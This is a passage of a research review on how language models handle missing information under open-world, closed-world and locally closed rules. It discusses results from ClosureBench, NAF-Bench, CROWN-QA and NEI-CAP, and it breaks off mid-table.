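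Some figures are odd enough to call for caution. Llama's 0.3% on true and false questions is far below the 33% expected from random guessing among three answers. GPT-4o's reported total with an option left out is 40.4%, but with equal numbers of both kinds of question it should be the average of the two recalls, about 43%. Problems like these probably don't explain shifts of 40 or 50 points, but they may explain differences of a few points.

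### Correct answers from statistical cues

A model may also reach the right answers without applying any rule about evidence. If a feature of the dataset happens to correlate with one answer, the model can learn to answer from that feature instead of reasoning through the question.

Dataset designers block the simplest cues. ProofWriter has equal shares of each answer, so always answering "true" scores no better than chance. Creswell and Shanahan point out that the dataset pairs every statement with its negation, so a model that ignored the facts and rules would score only 50% on their true-or-false questions. Neither measure removes cues in the facts and rules themselves. For instance, a longer list of rules tends to make more statements provable, so a model could learn to answer "true" when the list is long.

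Knowledge of the world is another possible cue. Creswell and colleagues found that, on multiple-choice versions of their reasoning tasks, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 57.3% and one with 280 billion scored 51.5%. They suggest that the larger model may have relied more on prior knowledge, such as that sheep fear wolves, when the text contradicted it, but say this needs further study. When the text doesn't settle whether a statement is true, a model like that would answer "true" if the statement is plausible and "false" if it is implausible. FLD avoids the problem by using nonsense sentences.

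Checking a system's proofs gives some idea of how often it answers correctly without reasoning correctly. Tafjord and colleagues compared their system, ProofWriter, with an earlier one, PRover, on closed-world questions. When a question needed five steps of reasoning, both systems answered correctly 99.3% of the time, but PRover gave a fully correct proof for only 65.1% and ProofWriter for 86.4%. A single wrong link made a whole proof count as wrong. PRover also produced its proofs separately from its answers, so a bad proof doesn't establish that a cue produced the answer. Still, these proof errors make the 99.3% weak evidence that either system reasoned as intended.

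A more direct check is to change the suspected cue without changing the logic. For example, adding ten rules about people who never appear in the facts should not affect whether Dave is quiet. A model that follows the closed-world rule will still answer "false", but one that relies on the length of the list may change its answer.

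## ClosureBench and three rules for missing information

Another way to find out which rule a model follows is to change the instructed rule while keeping the facts and the question fixed. ClosureBench, which Belardinelli and colleagues published in November 2026, applies this rule-change test to 320 short scenarios. Each scenario appears once with each of the open-world, closed-world and locally closed rules in the prompt, for a total of 960 questions.

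A program generated the scenarios from templates in eight settings, including hospital access, cloud software and a lending library. In 192 scenarios the source neither supports nor contradicts the statement, so the correct answer depends on the rule for missing information. In some of these, the record just lacks the relevant fact. For example, a machine part has passed its visual check, and the question is whether it also has release approval. Others add a distracting, unrelated fact, or the question is about the conclusion of a rule when the record lacks one of that rule's conditions. In half of the 192 scenarios, the locally closed prompt includes a statement that the source is complete on the matter in question.

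The remaining 128 scenarios are controls. In 64 of them the statement follows from the facts and rules, and in the other 64 the record explicitly denies it. This gives the following numbers of correct answers:

| Correct answer | Open-world prompt | Closed-world prompt | Locally closed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| false | 64 | 256 | 160 |
| unknown | 192 | 0 | 96 |

### The Service F example

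In one scenario, the record contains a single fact, that a piece of software called Service F passed its unit tests, and no negative facts. It also contains one rule, that a service may deploy to production if it passed its unit tests and has deployment approval. The model has to judge the statement "Service F may deploy to production".

Applied to this scenario, the steps behind the answer key go as follows:

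1. Apply the rules until nothing new follows. The only rule needs deployment approval as well as passed tests, and the record doesn't show any approval, so nothing follows.
2. If the statement is now among the facts and conclusions, answer "true". It isn't.
3. If the record explicitly negates the statement, answer "false". It doesn't.
4. Otherwise, apply the rule for missing information.

Only the last step differs between the three prompts. The open-world prompt does not declare the record complete for any kind of fact, so the answer is "unknown". The closed-world prompt declares it complete for all five kinds of fact in the scenario, so the answer is "false". The locally closed prompt declares it complete only for deployment approvals and permissions to deploy. The statement is about a permission to deploy, so the answer is again "false". If that prompt had declared the record complete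 only for incident notes, the answer would have been "unknown".

Belardinelli and colleagues report that the common mistake is to answer "unknown" to the locally closed version, although the prompt largely rules out this reading. A separate note states that if the record is complete for a kind of fact, any statement of that kind that is neither given nor derivable is false, even without an explicit negative fact. The prompt also gives the statement in code form, `may_deploy::Service F`, and lists `may_deploy` among the complete kinds, so the model only has to check the list to see that the rule applies.

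### What one fixed rule can score

A model that always applies the closed-world rule, whatever the prompt, answers 672 of the 960 questions correctly, or 70%. It gets all 384 control questions right, along with the 192 discriminating questions that have a closed-world prompt and the 96 that have a locally closed prompt and a source that is complete on the matter. A model that always applies the open-world rule gets the same total, because it is right on all the control questions, the 192 discriminating questions with an open-world prompt, and the other 96 with a locally closed prompt.

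Switch accuracy is the share of scenarios in which a model is right under every version of the rule. Both of these models score 0% on the 192 scenarios where the correct answer depends on the rule. In each of those scenarios, the correct answer is "unknown" under one prompt and "false" under another, so a model with a fixed rule gives the same answer to both and gets at least one wrong.

A model could fail less crudely by following the open-world and closed-world prompts but treating every locally closed prompt as an open-world one. It would get only 96 questions wrong, for an overall accuracy of 90%, but its switch accuracy would be 50%.

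More generally, a wrong answer can spoil at most one scenario, and one scenario is a 192nd of the switch score but contains three of the 960 questions. Since 960 is five times 192, this gives a lower limit:

switch accuracy ≥ 1 − 5 × (1 − total accuracy)

A total of 80% or less therefore guarantees nothing about whether the model can switch rules. At 95%, the guarantee is still only 75%.

### Where the six models went wrong

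Belardinelli and colleagues ran six models three times each at temperature 0. The last four columns below give the average number of wrong answers per run, calculated from the published percentages and rounded. The "complete" and "not complete" columns each cover 96 discriminating questions with a locally closed prompt.

| Model | Total accuracy | Switch accuracy | All errors | Complete ("false" correct) | Not complete ("unknown" correct) | Other questions |
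|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.86% | 99.31% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.59% | 78.47% | 42 | 41 | 0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.61% | 77.43% | 61 | 36 | 0 | 25 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.31% | 68.75% | 93 | 48 | 0 | 45 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 80.38% | 27.60% | 188 | 66 | 66 | 57 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.18% | 18.23% | 277 | 92 | 46 | 139 |

Very few of these errors are on control questions, so the models' difficulty was with missing information. The published switch accuracies imply that four of the models got every control question right in all three runs. Mistral Small got about 98% of the control scenarios fully right, and Llama Scout more than 99%.

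Mistral Medium is the clearest case. About 41 of its 42 errors are on questions where the prompt declares the source complete on the matter, so "false" is correct. These errors account for every scenario it failed. Nearly every error fell in a different scenario, so its switch accuracy is almost as low as it could be with that many errors. With a closed-world prompt, it made at most about one mistake per run on the 192 discriminating questions. It could evidently treat missing information as false when the source was complete on everything, but it often failed to when the source was complete on only some matters.

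This is under-closure, which means answering "unknown" when a complete source makes "false" correct. When Min and colleagues stated no rule, Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B and Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned towards the opposite error, over-closure.

When the prompt states the locally closed rule, that rule describes Mistral Medium's answers better than the open-world rule does. On the 192 discriminating questions, the locally closed rule predicts 78% of the model's answers. The open-world rule predicts at most 72%, even if every wrong answer about a complete matter was "unknown". Mistral Medium has a systematic error, but we can't describe it as following an implicit open-world rule, because an implicit rule has to describe the answers better than the instructed rule does.

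The two rules predict DeepSeek Flash's answers almost equally well, at about 75%. For Llama Scout, the instructed rule predicts only 28% of the answers on these questions and the open-world rule up to 74%, so it is reasonable to call the open-world rule its implicit rule. But the open-world rule still leaves a lot unexplained. A model that always followed it would make no errors where the source is not complete, and Llama Scout made 46.

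Mistral Small was right on about 32% of the questions where the source is complete and 31% of those where it isn't. If a model ignored the list of complete matters and answered only "false" or "unknown", its two recalls should add up to about 100%, because whatever it lost on one group it would gain on the other. Mistral Small's add up to only 63%, and Llama Scout's to 57%. Either these models sometimes call an unsupported statement true, or the list affects their answers in the wrong direction. The summary figures aren't enough to tell which, but one could count the answers in the scored outputs included in the public dataset.

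Chance also affects some models more than their total accuracy suggests. At temperature 1, DeepSeek Pro's total accuracy dropped only from 93.61% to 90.55%, but its switch accuracy dropped from 77.43% to 61.11%. DeepSeek Flash lost less than 2 points of total accuracy and almost 10 points of switch accuracy. Mistral Medium's scores barely changed on either measure, which fits its more regular errors.

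### Choosing an action

An extension called Ask/Act turns each answer into a decision. The model should approve a request if the statement is true, deny it if false, and ask for more information if unknown. For Service F, the model should ask with the open-world prompt and deny with the other two. A model that asks also has to name the missing fact and write a question about it, which resembles the missing-fact task in ProofWriter.

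In 288 of the questions, a denial is correct because missing information counts as false. The share of these questions that instead drew a request for more information was 45.6% for Llama Scout, 39.0% for Mistral Small, 23.4% for Mistral Medium, 21.8% for DeepSeek Pro, 21.1% for DeepSeek Flash and 0% for Llama Maverick. If a company used a model that made this error to control deployments, someone would look for an approval that the record already rules out. This is less dangerous than deploying without approval, but it defeats the purpose of keeping a complete record.

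Mistral Medium's 23.4% comes to about 67 unnecessary requests per run, more than its 42 errors on the original questions. Choosing an action therefore seems to have made the problem worse. The comparison is imperfect because the Ask/Act prompt also requires six response fields, while the original requires two.

### Keeping two sources apart

The SourceScope extension gives a model information from sources that differ in completeness. The model must report the truth value, which source it used, and whether a missing entry in that source counts as open or closed. It can err by treating an open source as complete or a complete source as open.

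| Model | Truth value correct | All three fields correct | Open source treated as complete | Complete source treated as open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.0% | 95.4% | 0% | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 95.7% | 93.5% | 0% | 14.5% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 91.6% | 79.3% | 0% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5% | 85.2% | 29.7% | 4.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 76.9% | 70.7% | 2.7% | 71.1% |
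| Mistral Small 4 | 76.2% | 61.8% | 8.5% | 77.0% |

DeepSeek Flash's main error reversed when it was given two sources. With locally closed prompts in the original benchmark, it made no errors when the source was not complete but missed about half of the questions when the source was complete. With two sources, it more often erred by treating the open source as complete. A model's tendency to answer "unknown" on one task is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave on another, even when both tasks come from the same benchmark and state the rules equally plainly.

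The gap between the first two columns is the share of responses that gave the correct truth value with the wrong source, the wrong treatment of missing entries, or both. For Mistral Medium, this was about 12%. A test that scored only the truth value would have marked these responses as correct.

### Changing the rule during a conversation

ClosureShift consists of 100 dialogues in which the rule changes between turns. In the Service F example, the record would not be complete on any subject in the first turn, so the answer would be "unknown". In the second turn, it would be complete on every subject, and the answer would change to "false". In the third turn, it would be complete on only some subjects. The answer should stay "false" if these include permission to deploy, and return to "unknown" if they don't.

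All six models were right at least 99% of the time when the answer was supposed to change. They differed on the 50 dialogues in which it was supposed to stay "false" in the third turn:

| Model | Correct when the answer should stay "false" | All three turns correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 82.0% | 91.0% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 66.7% | 83.3% |
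| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 58.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.0% | 50.0% |

Llama Scout's results almost exactly fit the rule that a missing fact is false only if the source is complete on everything, and is otherwise unknown. A model that followed this rule would handle every change correctly, wrongly abandon every "false" answer that should have stayed, and get all three turns right in half of the dialogues. Llama Scout did this, apart from one or two answers per run.

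The same rule would score 90% on the original benchmark, though, where Llama Scout scored 71%, so it fits the model's answers well in the dialogues but poorly on the single questions. This may be because the earlier turns in a dialogue draw attention to what has changed. That would help the model detect that the record is no longer complete on everything, but not that it is still complete on the matter in question.

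These dialogues also show the danger of testing only whether an answer changes. A model that changes its answer whenever the instructions change would score very well on the first measure, and only the cases where the answer should stay the same would reveal the flaw.

### How far the results reach

Llama Maverick's results make it unlikely that such consistent errors come from a wrong answer key. Across three runs, it agreed with the key on 287 of the 288 questions that gave the other models the most trouble. Such close agreement would be hard to explain if the key were faulty or the prompt ambiguous. Llama Maverick also could not have learned the answers from a leaked copy of the published benchmark, since Meta released the model in 2025. Leakage could become a problem for later models, and Belardinelli and colleagues advise future studies to check for it.

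The ranking doesn't follow the models' age or developer. Llama Maverick is older than the DeepSeek and Mistral models it beats, and the other Llama 4 model came last. Six models are too few to attribute the differences to any particular feature of their design or training.

The wording of the questions limits what the scores mean. Template text makes the answer key easy to check, but the questions have little variety and are occasionally ungrammatical ("does not has security clearance"). The scenarios are also short, usually with one or two facts and at most one rule. Belardinelli and colleagues did not test natural paraphrases, and they present the results as a measure of obedience to stated rules, which is narrower than reasoning about real records. The extensions are similarly limited because no model operated a real tool or controlled a real deployment.

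Stating the rule makes a failure easier to interpret, because a model that answers "unknown" about Service F didn't have to guess whether the record was complete. But it also makes a success less informative, because most real sources don't come with a list of the matters on which they are complete. A model could score 100% on ClosureBench and still misjudge an ordinary register or a page of search results.

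The results also leave out the strongest models of late 2026. The closest evidence on those comes from Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, who tested whether models follow a stated interpretation of the word "not". Their benchmark, NAF-Bench, uses generated sets of rules in which the interpretations can disagree. One example has four rules:

- a is true if b is true.
- b is true if c is not true.
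- c is true if d is not true.
- d is true if b is not true.

Whether a is true depends on the interpretation. Under negation as failure, a program searching for a proof goes round the loop forever. A second interpretation makes a "undefined". The other two are based on stable assignments of truth values, which are roughly those in which each statement is true exactly when a rule supports it. No such assignment exists here, because the loop would make b both true and not true. One interpretation counts a as true if it is true in at least one stable assignment, so the answer is "no". The other counts a as true if it is true in all of them, which holds trivially when there are none, so the answer is "yes".

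Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave the correct answer under every stated interpretation on the main set of 120 programs. The older o4-mini scored 94.8%, and most of its errors were on questions where "undefined" was correct. Three open-weight models, Qwen2.5-coder 32B, DeepSeek-R1 32B and Llama3-8B, scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the model and the interpretation. Bao and colleagues also found that these three models were sensitive to the order of the rules on more than half of the reshuffled but logically identical rule sets.

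Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore probably do well on ClosureBench too. This is a guess, because NAF-Bench applies one interpretation to a whole set of rules, while the ClosureBench questions that Mistral Medium failed require a model to treat some missing facts as false and others as unknown within the same record.

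## CROWN-QA and when a missing entry justifies "no"

Outside ClosureBench, someone who doesn't find an item on a list usually has to work out whether the list covers everything the question asks about. Min and colleagues published CROWN-QA in August 2026 to test this one step.

Their main example is about an invented conference, MLConf 2024. The question is whether any paper, in any track, had a title containing "calibrated retrieval". The model sees a list of titles, none of which contains the phrase. The titles stay the same, but their source varies:

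| Source of the titles | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Top 20 results of a keyword search across all tracks | unknown |
| Official index of the whole conference | no |
| Official index of the main track only | unknown |

The keyword search may have missed a matching paper. The main-track index lists every main-track paper, but a matching paper could have appeared in another track. Only the conference-wide index justifies a "no".

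### The formal condition

Let S(q) be the scope of the question, meaning the period, people, documents or tracks it asks about, and let S(E) be the scope that the evidence describes. If nothing in the evidence supports a "yes", the correct answer is "no" when both of these hold, and "unknown" otherwise:

- The evidence is complete for S(E).
- S(q) ⊆ S(E), meaning that the question's scope lies inside the evidence's scope.

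The search results fail the completeness condition, and the main-track index fails the containment condition. Containment depends on meaning, so a complete index of 2024 papers covers a question about March 2024 even if the word "March" does not appear in the index.

This is the locally closed rule, with completeness judged relative to the question. Razniewski and colleagues similarly define a database as complete for a query if the query returns the same entries as it would from an ideal database that holds every true fact. In their example, the database lists only two of Marie Curie's 37 awards, so it is far from complete for her awards, but it is complete for her place of birth because it lists one and nobody has more than one.

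A "no" in CROWN-QA depends on the source being genuine. If the official index had accidentally left out a paper, "no" would still be the correct answer.

### Synthetic pairs and real documents

The main part of the benchmark has 2,500 synthetic pairs about student records, grant exclusions, drug contraindications, legal rules and catalogues. The two versions in a pair have the same question and facts, and differ only in how the text describes the source's coverage. In one version the source is complete and covers the question, so the answer is "no". In the other the answer is "unknown", because the source is partial (1,250 pairs) or complete only for the wrong scope (the other 1,250).

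If every complete source carried the words "complete list", a model could succeed by looking for that phrase. The pairs therefore express coverage in four ways:

- Explicit wording, such as "this is the complete list".
- A paraphrase, such as "the official registry of all X".
- Implicit wording, where only the type of source indicates the coverage. In one pair, the same three paper titles come from a "master index" or a "highlights digest".
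- Adversarial wording, where the text prominently mentions a complete source but doesn't establish that the entries shown cover the question.

A second part has 533 sets of three questions based on real documents. Of these, 266 use conference proceedings from the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics papers, and 267 use drug labels from DailyMed, a US government database. The question in one set is whether Section 5 of the atropine label contains the phrase "Impaired Renal Function". The displayed text is all of Section 5, only subsection 5.2, or the label's highlights, which carry a warning that they leave out information. For proceedings, it is every title from two collections, every title from one of them, or a selection from both. Because the text itself changes along with its coverage, these sets are less tightly controlled than the synthetic pairs.

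Min and colleagues report four scores. The over-closure rate is the share of "unknown" questions that a model answers "no", and the under-closure rate is the share of "no" questions that it answers "unknown". Balanced accuracy is 100% minus the average of these two rates, if every answer is readable. The paired score is the share of synthetic pairs in which the model answers both versions correctly. It resembles switch accuracy, except that the source's coverage changes while the rule stays the same.

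No question in CROWN-QA has "yes" as its correct answer. A model that always answers "no" or always answers "unknown" therefore has a balanced accuracy of 50% and a paired score of 0%.

### Results with no rule stated

The plainest prompt asked whether the absence "licenses a negative answer" and offered two labels, CERTIFIED_NEGATIVE and UNKNOWN, without defining either. The models were Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, which are small open-weight models, and Claude Haiku 4.5. These are their scores on the synthetic pairs, in per cent:

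| Model | Balanced accuracy | Over-closure | Under-closure | Paired score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.6 | 37.2 | 21.6 | 42.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.7 | 40.8 | 11.8 | 47.6 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 61.5 | 76.0 | 0.9 | 23.2 |

All three models answered "no" when "unknown" was correct more often than they made the reverse error, which Gemma almost never made. They answered "no" to both versions of a pair more often when the list was partial than when it had the wrong scope. Gemma did so in 97.9% of partial-list pairs and 53.9% of wrong-scope pairs, Haiku in 67.9% and 13.3%, and Qwen in 56.6% and 14.6%.

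The scores also show how the models failed. A pair contains two correct answers if the model gets both versions right, none if it gets both wrong, and one if it gives the same answer twice. Let a be the balanced accuracy, s the paired score and w the share of pairs wrong both ways. The average number of correct answers per pair is 2a, so:

2a = 2s + (1 − s − w)

w = s − (2a − 1)

For Qwen, w is 42.8 − 41.2 = 1.6%, and for Haiku and Gemma it is about 0.2%. If a model's errors on the two versions were independent, w would equal the over-closure rate times the under-closure rate, which is 8.0% for Qwen and 4.8% for Haiku. So when a model failed a pair, it nearly always gave the same answer to both versions, and the change in coverage had no effect on its answer.

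When w is close to zero, the paired score is roughly 2a − 1, so it gives little information beyond accuracy. This formula explains almost all of Gemma's drop from 61.5% accuracy to a paired score of 23.2%.

These results describe the models' defaults rather than implicit rules, because the prompt stated no rule to depart from. The labels were also undefined, so a model could take "certified negative" to mean only that the phrase is missing from the titles shown, which is true in both versions.

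### Adding the rule and other instructions

In a second prompt, Min and colleagues explained that "no" requires complete evidence for the exact scope of the question, and that partial, unspecified or mismatched coverage means "unknown". They then tried supplementing this rule by telling the model to be cautious and answer "unknown" whenever it was uncertain about the coverage, by having it review its first answer in a second call, or by asking it to reason step by step.

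They also tested the certificate format, which has separate fields for the question's scope, the evidence's coverage and a final judgement. Only the final judgement counts towards the score.

Each cell gives the balanced accuracy, followed by the over-closure and under-closure rates in brackets, in per cent.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 79.9 (26.9 / 13.2) | 83.5 (13.3 / 19.6) | 75.0 (44.6 / 5.4) |
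| Rule, caution | 78.2 (13.0 / 30.6) | 83.1 (12.1 / 21.7) | 81.1 (31.0 / 6.8) |
| Rule, review | 74.5 (8.8 / 42.3) | 85.2 (16.6 / 13.1) | 73.1 (51.8 / 2.0) |
| Rule, reasoning | 83.9 (27.9 / 4.4) | 89.9 (12.4 / 7.8) | 85.2 (24.8 / 4.9) |
| Certificate | 82.8 (20.4 / 14.0) | 87.9 (13.3 / 11.0) | 71.2 (55.6 / 1.9) |
| Certificate, reasoning | 85.7 (24.6 / 4.0) | 87.9 (17.6 / 6.6) | 79.1 (40.3 / 1.6) |

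Stating the rule raised every model's accuracy, but it also changed the direction of Haiku's errors, which went from mostly over-closure to mostly under-closure.

With the cautious instruction, Qwen's accuracy fell only slightly, from 79.9% to 78.2%, but its over-closure rate fell from 26.9% to 13.0% and its under-closure rate rose from 13.2% to 30.6%. Someone checking a list of drug contraindications would probably prefer the cautious version, because a false "no" could lead to a dangerous prescription, while someone using a complete exclusion list to clear grant applicants quickly would prefer the other version.

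The same instruction barely affected Haiku and made Gemma more accurate. Reviewing the first answer pushed Qwen further towards "unknown" and Gemma further towards "no". Reasoning raised the accuracy of all three models but clearly reduced over-closure only in Gemma. Qwen and Haiku improved by answering "no" more often when the source was complete.

### Implicitly partial lists

The pairs were hardest when only the type of source indicates the coverage. For these pairs, the table gives the percentage of complete versions, then of partial versions, that each model got right.

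| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 86.5 / 24.7 | 96.2 / 13.1 | 100 / 0 |
| Rule | 89.7 / 19.9 | 82.4 / 27.9 | 100 / 0 |
| Rule, caution | 72.1 / 36.2 | 76.6 / 39.7 | 100 / 0 |
| Rule, review | 53.8 / 57.7 | 93.3 / 22.4 | 100 / 0 |
| Rule, reasoning | 91.7 / 16.0 | 92.9 / 22.1 | 98.7 / 6.7 |

No model got both versions right in more than 17.6% of these pairs under any prompt, although random guessing would give 25%. The models did worse than chance because they nearly always gave both versions the same answer, most often "no".

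Qwen's two figures total 108% to 112% in every row. A model that ignored the type of source would total 100%, whichever answer it favoured. The prompts therefore changed how often Qwen answered "no" to these questions but hardly affected its ability to tell a master index from a highlights digest.

Reasoning helps these models use a stated limit, but it does little when they have to infer the limit from a phrase like "briefing summary". With only the rule in the prompt, Gemma over-closed on about half of the explicitly partial lists, Qwen on 35% to 40% and Haiku on about 2%. These rates are calculated from the paired scores and the accuracy gains from reasoning that Min and colleagues report. With reasoning, Gemma over-closed on fewer than 1% of these lists, Qwen on about 5% at most and Haiku on none.

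Gemma also meets the definition of following an implicit rule. With the instructed rule in the prompt, the closed-world rule predicts about 79% of its answers on the 1,250 pairs with a partial list, and the instructed rule predicts about 66%. The instructed rule predicts its answers better on the pairs where the source had the wrong scope, so the closed-world rule describes only part of Gemma's behaviour.

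The type of source may not settle how complete a list is. An "activity feed", for example, might show everything that happened. But the low scores weren't limited to activity feeds. The partial lists also came from update bulletins, highlights digests and briefing summaries, and no model got more than 32% of any of the four types right under the four main prompts (no rule, the rule, the rule with reasoning, and the certificate). Min and colleagues report no human results, so we don't know how often people would agree with the answer key.

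Research suggests that people treat completeness as a matter of degree. *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) gives the example of asking the organizer of a staff picnic whether a colleague called Smith is coming. The organizer replies that Smith hasn't said he isn't coming. This is weak evidence that he is coming if nobody has answered the invitation yet, but strong evidence if everyone has.

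They also asked 72 students to rate, from 0 to 10, how convincing it is when a source does not mention something. The sources were a library catalogue, hospital notes, a newspaper archive and a train timetable. The ratings differed considerably between sources, and a missing statement was always less convincing than a positive one. When a catalogue did not say that a book was on the shelf, students gave the conclusion that it wasn't there an average rating of only 4.0. A task with two labels requires a cut-off for judgements like these, and people might choose different ones.

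### What the certificates add

The certificates give some evidence on whether the models misjudged the sources or ignored the rule. A script compared each incorrect certificate with the answer key and recorded the first wrong field.

| Model | Incorrect certificates | Question's scope wrong first | Evidence's coverage wrong first | Only the final judgement wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 858 | 24.4% | 50.1% | 25.5% |
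| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 606 | 23.9% | 45.4% | 30.7% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 1,438 | 26.7% | 72.0% | 1.3% |

Gemma almost never described both scopes adequately and then gave the wrong judgement. Mistaking partial sources for complete ones explains this better than knowing a source is partial and answering "no" anyway. Haiku described both scopes adequately in almost a third of its errors, and misreading the source can't easily explain those errors.

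This evidence is weaker for Gemma than it appears. The certificate format raised Gemma's over-closure rate from 44.6% to 55.6%, so some of the errors may come from the format itself. For any of the models, the answer may also not have depended on the stated coverage.

### Real proceedings and drug labels

On the real proceedings, Qwen made the opposite error. The table shows the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly.

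| Model and prompt | All titles from both collections ("no") | All titles from one collection ("unknown") | Selected titles from both ("unknown") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no rule | 35.0 | 93.6 | 73.7 |
| Qwen, rule | 0.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen, rule and reasoning | 88.7 | 99.6 | 66.5 |
| Qwen, certificate | 93.2 | 100 | 91.7 |
| Haiku, no rule | 62.8 | 63.2 | 20.3 |
| Haiku, rule | 99.2 | 32.7 | 3.0 |
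| Haiku, rule and reasoning | 100 | 98.1 | 27.8 |
| Haiku, certificate | 95.5 | 100 | 12.0 |
| Gemma, no rule | 97.0 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Gemma, rule | 99.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma, rule and reasoning | 100 | 93.6 | 3.4 |
| Gemma, certificate | 100 | 98.9 | 1.9 |

With the rule in the prompt, Qwen answered "unknown" to every question about proceedings, and Gemma answered "no" to nearly every one. Their balanced accuracies were almost identical, at 50.0% and 49.8%. All of Qwen's answers match the open-world rule and almost all of Gemma's match the closed-world rule, although both models received the same locally closed instruction and the same documents.

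Qwen's under-closure also appeared on the drug labels. Given the full section, it answered "unknown" to 75.3% of the questions without a stated rule and 91.4% with the rule in the prompt. One possible explanation is that real documents seldom include a statement that they are complete, and the rule requires "unknown" when coverage is unspecified. But Qwen treated a "master index" and similar sources as complete in 89.7% of the implicit pairs under the same rule, so this explanation needs testing. Reasoning reduced its under-closure on the drug labels to 5.2%.

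Models also had difficulty with partial lists in the proceedings, and more consistently. No model under any prompt did better on the selected titles than on the single complete collection. On the selected titles, Haiku scored 3.0% with the rule alone, 27.8% with reasoning added, and 47.4% with a certificate and reasoning, while Gemma never exceeded 8.3%. With reasoning or a certificate, both models almost always recognized that one collection was too narrow.

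Incompleteness was easier to recognize in the drug labels. With reasoning, the three models recognized the highlights as incomplete in 85% to 100% of cases. The warning printed in the highlights may explain this, but drug labels differ from lists of titles in many other ways.

### Why the errors differ from those in ClosureBench

The usual error in ClosureBench was under-closure, whereas the three models in CROWN-QA tended towards over-closure on the synthetic pairs unless something in the prompt discouraged it.

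ClosureBench prompts state what is complete, while many CROWN-QA questions require the model to infer it. This difference may explain part of the gap, since Haiku's over-closure almost disappeared when the wording was explicit and the rule was in the prompt. But under those conditions Qwen and Gemma still over-closed on many explicitly partial lists, and their paired scores imply under-closure of at most about 6% and 3% on the matching complete lists. Stating the coverage therefore did not make these two models prone to under-closure, the common error in ClosureBench.

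The answer options differ too, as Belardinelli and colleagues offered "true", "false" and "unknown", while CROWN-QA has no "yes". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested older models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small-24B and Gemma-2-27B, and found a bias towards answering "no" regardless of what that answer implied. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (Song, Yu and Yoon, 2025) found that models tend to answer "no" to yes-or-no questions when they lack the relevant knowledge.

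These findings fit CROWN-QA only loosely. Song and colleagues found that an "I don't know" option generally reduced the bias and that step-by-step reasoning tended to increase it. But CROWN-QA always offers "unknown", and reasoning cut Gemma's over-closure by almost 20 points. A general preference for "no" would also produce more "false" answers in ClosureBench, but the common mistake there was giving too few.

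The form of the questions could also matter. Many ClosureBench questions are about the conclusion of a rule when one of its conditions is missing, which may make "unknown" seem like the natural answer. CROWN-QA mostly presents lists, which people often expect to be exhaustive. Razniewski and colleagues give the example "Marie Curie brought her daughters Irène and Eve to school", from which most readers would conclude that she had no other children. Models trained on human writing may have learned the same expectation, but neither benchmark tests this.

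The two studies have no models in common, so differences in training could explain the whole contrast. Running Mistral Medium 3.5 on the explicit CROWN-QA pairs and Gemma-4-12B on the locally closed ClosureBench prompts would show whether each model still makes its usual error when the benchmark changes. Adding a "yes" option to CROWN-QA, along with questions whose correct answer is "yes", would test the effect of the answer options.

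## Fact-checking with missing evidence

A fact-checking system receives a claim and some evidence, and usually has to choose between three verdicts: "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". The last is equivalent to "unknown" in the logic benchmarks, and it can be correct even if the claim is in fact true or false.

Suppose the claim is that a school opened in 1920, and the evidence says only that the school is in Paris and teaches art. A system could answer "refuted" because the evidence doesn't say when the school opened, which is over-closure. It could also answer "supported" because the evidence is about the right school. That answer fits a different rule, roughly "same subject, so true".

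*Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) recounts a 2019 finding by Schuster and colleagues about FEVER, a large benchmark of claims about Wikipedia content. Classifiers that saw only the claims could solve part of the benchmark and were competitive with classifiers that also read the evidence. Later work on such shortcuts has also looked mostly at the claims, but a benchmark's evidence can give away the answer too.

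### How benchmark builders make evidence insufficient

For a supported or refuted claim, annotators can mark the sentences that settle it. When the correct verdict is "not enough information", no such sentences exist, so whoever builds the benchmark has to decide what to put in the evidence field. NEI-CAP, a testing procedure that Qiu and colleagues published in May 2026, keeps a record of that choice for every example. Their main experiment compares five kinds of evidence:

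| Kind | What the evidence field contains | Possible shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | an empty or fixed "no evidence" marker | no text |
| Unrelated | a passage about something else | wrong topic |
| Position-biased | sentences from predictable places that don't settle the claim | position or source |
| Near-miss | a passage that shares many words with the claim but doesn't settle it | shared words taken for support |
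| Cited | text from a document cited for the claim, without the decisive sentences | relevant source taken for proof |

The tests draw on SciFact, a set of expert-written scientific claims with evidence from research abstracts. Each version has the same 76 supported claims, 40 refuted claims and 61 with insufficient evidence. Only the evidence for those 61 changes, so researchers can train a model on one kind of insufficient evidence and test it on another.

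The main model was DeBERTa-v3-base, a small model that classifies text but cannot generate it. It received the claim and the evidence but no instructions. Like the models that Tafjord and colleagues trained on ProofWriter, it had to learn from the answers in its training data how to treat missing information.

The table gives its F1 score on "not enough information", where 1 is perfect.

| Trained on | Blank | Position-biased | Unrelated | Near-miss | Cited |
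|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 1.000 | 0.947 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
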